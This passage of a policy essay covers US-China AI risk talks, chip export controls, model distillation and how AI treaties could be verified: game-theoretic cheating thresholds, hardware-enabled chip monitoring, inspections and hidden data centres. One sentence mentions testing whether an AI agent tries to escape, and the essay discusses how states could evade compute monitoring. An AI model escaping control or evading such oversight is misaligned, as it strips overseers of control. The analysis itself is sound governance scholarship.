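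The channel would also have to survive political crises. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

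Their example also shows how such talks can fail. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. The two militaries went about 20 months without these meetings at a time when they had good reason to fear a misunderstanding. They have met twice a year since then, and held talks in Shanghai the week of the Shenzhen summit.

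An alert line might survive a crisis better than scheduled meetings, because a government can use it without seeming to do the other side a favour. Triolo thinks it could remain useful when tension is high, but that its durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The governments could begin with a short notice of when an incident started, what it affected and whether it is over, without explaining how the model works.

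### What each government wants

The public positions of the two governments overlap on human control and on the danger of misuse, but not on much else.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI | Keep its lead and refuse to slow down | Promote development while improving governance |
| International rules | Oppose global regulation | Cooperate internationally, with a central role for the United Nations |
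| Human control | A person involved in major military operations | AI always under human control |
| Purpose of the talks | Limit misuse, exchange testing methods and prevent misunderstandings | Manage AI risks and steady the wider relationship |
| Advanced chips | Keep the best ones from China | Stop further controls and build its own |

Trump stated his position on international AI rules most clearly at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling AI "almost completely good", although he added that it had some bad elements and needed careful watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's.

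China has argued for governing AI through the United Nations since its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. But its support for safety cooperation is not an offer to slow down, because a government can insist on human control and still develop AI as fast as it can. In the May statement announcing the talks, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called on the two countries to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance.

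If Trump meant what he said, the United States prefers racing to joint restraint, and better monitoring of China would not change that preference. His remarks are weak evidence of this, though, because a leader who hopes for a good bargain also has reason to sound uninterested in one. His response to a detailed Chinese offer of mutual limits could show what he really prefers, but no such offer is public.

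The governments may also value the talks for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier AI dialogue that China seemed to treat partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, while the United States treated it as specialised work on security risks. This difference can help the two sides agree to meet, but a government that values the talks as a sign of good relations may cancel them over an unrelated dispute, such as one about Taiwan.

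### The chip rule and the copying of models

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The United States already limited direct sales of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. On 17 November, China warned that it would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead.

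The security case for the rule is that advanced chips could strengthen China's military as well as its AI industry. Bessent also argued that a technological lead was the best American defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The limits still allow China to buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, with a licence, but Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce because China was trying to build its own chips.

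China's main objection is that controls damage the relationship the two presidents say they want. Chinese commentators also doubt that controls will work. They broadly agree that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). This prediction and the American case can both be right, because controls might slow China for several years and also help its chipmakers by giving them a protected market.

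China can retaliate by restricting minerals that American industry needs. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Both sides now have more to lose if the talks fail, as did the powers that each prepared threats before bargaining.

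Chip controls also do not stop a company from copying a rival's model through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The copier avoids much of the computing and research that the original required. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. American developers regard unauthorised distillation as theft, and Asia Times listed intellectual property protection among the main subjects for the September summit.

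Distillation can reduce the reward for racing. Suppose a new model costs 100 to develop and would earn 150 if nobody copied it. If a rival's copy takes 60 of this income, the developer earns 90 and loses 10. This might please someone who wants AI to slow down, but a copy may lack the original's safeguards, and it reduces the lead that a cautious developer could use for safety work. Fear of copying also gives companies a reason to hide more of what their models do, which makes outside testing harder.

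Officials could keep this dispute separate from the safety talks by exchanging tests instead of models. For example, a test of whether an AI agent tries to escape need not reveal how an American model was built. Tests of dangerous skills are harder to share, because they could show a rival which skills to develop.

### Whether chip controls help or hurt cooperation

The new rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting or the reported understanding on military AI. The Straits Times noted that the Chinese account of the meeting called for coordination on AI safety without addressing the chip restrictions. So chip restrictions and narrow safety talks can coexist, at least for a time.

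Export controls may even have encouraged Beijing to keep talking. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that China wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. But talking to avoid controls does not make Beijing more willing to restrain its own AI. And if Washington keeps adding controls while the talks go well, Beijing will learn that talking does not prevent them.

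In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a wider American lead would make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing. Doubling the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the leader willing to pause however small the harm from losing control, but raises the level of harm at which the laggard would join from 3.6 to about 4.1. Trump instead treated the American lead as a reason not to pause. He may think the danger is much smaller than the 15 percent the model assumes.

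Export controls could help more directly if Washington were willing to relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint. Suppose China would gain 3 from access to advanced chips, and the United States would lose 1 by allowing it. Suppose also that China would lose 2 from a limit on dangerous AI development, and the United States would gain 2. If China accepts the limit in return for the chips, each country has a net gain of 1.

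This bargain gets harder to reach as China's own chips improve. Once access to American chips is worth only 1 to China, the exchange would leave China worse off by 1. Bessent said China was probably many years behind, which would give Washington time to negotiate. The small number of orders for the H200 casts doubt on this because it suggests that China already places a fairly low value on the chips it can buy, although it might value the best ones much more.

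The chips could also help China break the limit, so the United States would want to release them gradually and stop if China cheated. China would want some assurance that a later administration or Congress would not cut off the supply even if it complied. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress took office in January. Even if Trump wanted to offer Beijing looser controls, he might not be able to promise that they would last.

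## Inspection and the time it takes to catch a cheat

An exchange of chips for restraint would last only if each side could tell when the other had broken it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave its members no reliable way to detect violations. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and it gave members nine months to destroy any they had or turn them to peaceful use, but it did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

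The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. Western governments learned the programme's scale only in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

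*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) to explain why biology is hard to inspect. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, and the plant around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Talks on adding inspections failed over commercial secrecy, export controls and defensive research.

AI poses a similar problem, because one data centre can run both permitted and forbidden work. Training the largest models, however, takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are easier to detect than a fermenter. But the Soviet Union needed years to build its arsenal, whereas a developer may need only months to train a model and can then copy it, so catching the breach even one year later could be too late.

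### When cheating pays

Suppose a state that cheats gains 10 if nobody finds out and loses 15 if it is caught, compared with keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is p, cheating does not pay when

10(1 − p) − 15p ≤ 0, that is, when p ≥ 0.4.

In general, to deter cheating, the probability of catching a cheat, p, must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from being caught. The loss might come from trade penalties, a renewed race or sabotage. If the gain were 10 and the loss only 1, p would have to be at least 10/11, or 91 percent, so inspection still has to be backed by a substantial penalty.

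This condition leaves out what the cheat learns before it is caught. Suppose secret research gains the cheat 2 a month, which it keeps even after inspectors find the research, and it still loses 15 when they do. If inspectors are certain to find the research but take eight months, the cheat gains 16 and loses 15, for a net gain of 1. Making it delete the forbidden model would help only if inspectors could find every copy, and even then its researchers would remember how they built it.

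If inspectors have the same chance of catching the cheat every month, each month of cheating gains the cheat 2 and risks a loss of 15. To deter cheating, the monthly chance must be at least 2/15, or about 13 percent, which means catching about 82 percent of violations within a year. A system that caught three-quarters of them in a year would easily pass the first test but fail this one. The pacing model of Fudenberg and Koh sets a similar limit on how long a firm's progress can stay hidden.

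### When knowledge carries over

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a race that follows a breach starts from the same position however long the breach went undetected. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption in their 2022 draft on sharing technology. In their model, each state keeps its stock of knowledge from one period to the next. A state that does research has some chance of making a discovery in each period. One discovery will bring transformative AI, but nobody knows beforehand which one.

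Under the pact, the lagging state stops its research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing with the knowledge they have by then.

Suppose the leader is four discoveries ahead, and secret research gives the laggard a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period. If the leader notices the cheating after five periods, the laggard has made two discoveries on average and halved the gap. Resuming the race is then a weaker punishment, because the laggard is more likely to win.

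The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but would have little reason to keep paying once the laggard was too far behind to threaten it. A single large payment would also fail, since the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its promise.

Stafford and Trager report that such pacts do not require perfect monitoring. The laggard has already conceded first place, so a little secret research may not worry the leader. A large project would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. This argument is more convincing for large training runs than for new algorithms, which a small team might discover with little equipment.

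### Chips that report on their own use

AI chips that record their own work could shorten the delay. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would seal each chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement that could use them. In a verification agreement, the chips can run anything, but each state must prove it has kept to the rules. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most member states.

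Aarne and Petrie judge each kind by how much it lets the first defector improve its chance of winning. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning the race V, and let losing it or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and f is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, cheating fails to pay when

V × (1 − d) × f < 1.

With V = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the cheat's chance of winning, f, must be below 0.74 to deter cheating. Each side's chance in an even race is 0.5, so a cheat needs a head start large enough to raise its chance from 0.5 to 0.74. Faster detection shortens the head start and keeps f closer to 0.5.

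Suppose a verification agreement exposes a breach quickly and limits f to 0.55. Suppose also that a state that secretly defeats the locks in a ruleset agreement gets 0.8, because its rivals' chips still enforce the rules. Cheating is then worth 0.74 under the verification agreement and 1.08 under the ruleset agreement. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable, even though its chips do not stop anyone from breaking the rules.

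But if a verification agreement collapsed, every state would be left with large numbers of unrestricted chips, the same danger that Forethought sees in Plan A. A ruleset agreement would also be safer if a cheat could win within hours, before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie find that implausible at present, but the 15-hour intelligence explosion that Forethought estimates for 2040 would be that fast.

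The threshold of 0.74 depends heavily on how much states value winning. If V is 2, f must be below 0.56, which leaves almost no room for a head start. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If a safe defeat is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold for V = 1.5 falls from 0.74 to 0.61, because a cheat loses less if the gamble fails.

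### What the chips could check, and when

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), designers want FlexHEG chips to prove how much computing a training run used, which data went into it and which training techniques the developer applied. The chips could also support negative claims. For example, if a chip can account for all its computing time, its owner can show that none of it went to a forbidden run. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could disable itself permanently.

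The chips could not report on computers that lack the device or rule out tampering with the device itself, so Aarne and Petrie still want random inspections.

| What inspectors visit | What they look for |
|---|---|
| FlexHEG devices | Tampering, or a device that its registered owner no longer has |
| Older AI chips without the device | Unregistered clusters powerful enough to break the rules |
| Data centres | Undeclared groups of AI chips |
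| Chip factories | Production of unregistered AI chips |
| Chipmaking machines | Machines missing from the factory or production line on record |

Inspectors would also test a sample of new devices. If they took apart one in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one sabotaged device if 1,000 had been sabotaged, but only about a 10 percent chance if 100 had been. Sampling therefore works best against large-scale fraud. It would do little to stop the theft of a finished model, since one compromised device might be enough.

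Each side might also suspect the other of hiding a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving every device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor, but both would have to trust the part that compares the outputs.

In April 2026, Ansari rated FlexHEG verification and secure on-chip metering as still needing research and development. He cites an estimate that chips with such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By that estimate, if full-scale work had begun that month, the chips would be in wide use sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

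Ansari rates physical inspection, cloud companies' usage records and basic power monitoring as usable now. Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of computing and power use, with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically measured how well the software works against someone trying to fool it.

### Inspection can also be spying

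The main political obstacle to inspection is that it may reveal more than cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an agreement must let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it learned against its rival than keep the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003. An AI laboratory might also refuse inspectors for reasons other than cheating, so a refusal isn't proof that it has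 cheated.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while the other watches. The first state keeps to the agreement when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) is the chance that the other state notices an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is how much the agreement adds to the two states' combined payoff, G is how much better off the cheat is with the new weapon than being punished, and k is the cost of the effort. As before, δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what tempts it to cheat.

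Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 5 and k is 0.1. The chance of detection in each period must then be at least 31 percent if λ is 0.2, and at least 56 percent if λ is 0.3. An AI project that could succeed quickly would therefore need much closer inspection than a slow one.

Closer inspection can tempt the inspecting state to break the agreement itself, because it reveals more secrets that state could use. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting state. If inspections detect cheating with probability p, they also reveal secrets worth 10p to that state if it breaks the agreement and uses them. It will then keep the agreement only if p is at most 0.3. If deterring the other state from cheating requires a p of at least 0.4, no level of inspection will keep both states in the agreement. If a better method halved the value of the secrets revealed at each p, any p between 0.4 and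 0.6 would work.

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, some agreement is always possible when inspection reveals nothing useful beyond compliance, however strong the temptation to cheat. They find a trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets in arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. They chose those cases themselves, so the figure does not measure how often secrecy prevents agreement. The trade-off still explains why the most successful limits between the world wars covered large warships, whose construction rivals could verify through spies rather than inspectors.

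### Counting chips and finding the missing ones

Counting chips reveals less than monitoring how they are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes recording every transfer along the supply chain, backed by factory inspections and inventory checks. This is feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC produces nearly all advanced processors.

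Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

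Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the site. The cooling for 1,000 such chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that size. A state that tried to hide a site could make it harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

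How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
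|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A low limit covers more of the dangerous work but is much harder to enforce. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site that satellites would probably miss could break it within a month. With a limit of 10²⁷, only a very large site could break it in under a year, which gives intelligence agencies and informants more time. A large site also employs more people, any of whom might become an informant, as Pasechnik did.

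If states tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would stop growing. A million missing chips are about 5 percent of today's total, but would be 0.6 percent after three years if the total doubled every year. Aarne and Petrie take some comfort from this kind of change, arguing that states with far more computing power will stay ahead and can use their better systems for defence. Koopmanschap and Barten worry that better algorithms will let ever fewer chips produce something dangerous. Both views could be right, because a hidden project with a shrinking share of the world's chips is less likely to win a race but could still cause an accident or carry out an attack that needs only a fixed amount of computing power.

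### Neutral inspectors and narrow checks

A neutral inspectorate could keep one state's officials out of another's laboratories. Daley imagines a jointly run body that would compare records of chip use with inventories and ask for access when they did not match. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and Iraq still feared American spying. Even neutral inspectors collect secrets, and the inspected government has to trust them not to pass those secrets on.

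Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the inspectors collect, keep and disclose. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but these results are far from showing that the method would work against a hostile state.

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) consider a more drastic arrangement, an international monopoly on the technology. They argue that this would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. Inspection would presumably be easier because any large AI project outside the monopoly would be a breach. The paper concludes that it is too early to say whether a monopoly, a treaty with verification or a ban on spreading the technology is the most feasible.

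Narrow checks are meant to settle one question without revealing anything else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons with a radiation detector, without opening the missiles. AI has no equivalent check that detects a harmful outcome in advance. A dangerous model and a harmless one may use the same chips and amount of power.

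AI inspectors could still check narrower facts, such as how much computing a run used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a declared cluster without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The records could help inspectors verify the owner's account of the work. Checks of this kind ease the conflict between transparency and secrecy at declared sites, but they don't help with undeclared ones.

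Even narrow answers can reveal something if inspectors ask enough times. Daley points out that a series of compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Better AI would help inspectors detect forbidden training, but it would also help them infer secrets from data that seemed harmless when the state agreed to share it.

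Checking that a machine is switched off may reveal less than any other inspection. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires owners to power down AI hardware when inspectors cannot be sure how it is being used. Inspectors then confirm that it stays off, which they can do without seeing any code or data. At a declared site, a complete halt is therefore easier to verify than a limit on the pace of AI work, which requires inspectors to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. However, a complete halt also stops useful computing.

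Daley notes that discovering a forbidden run comes too late to serve as a warning if the developer has already trained and copied the model. He wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase with the seriousness of the breach. Continuous records, like the real-time reports Kokotajlo wants, would leave time to respond but would also reveal more about the laboratory's work.

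Governments must also decide how much uncertainty to accept in verifying a treaty, and its opponents can always demand more certainty. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but seismology alone did not determine either number. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.
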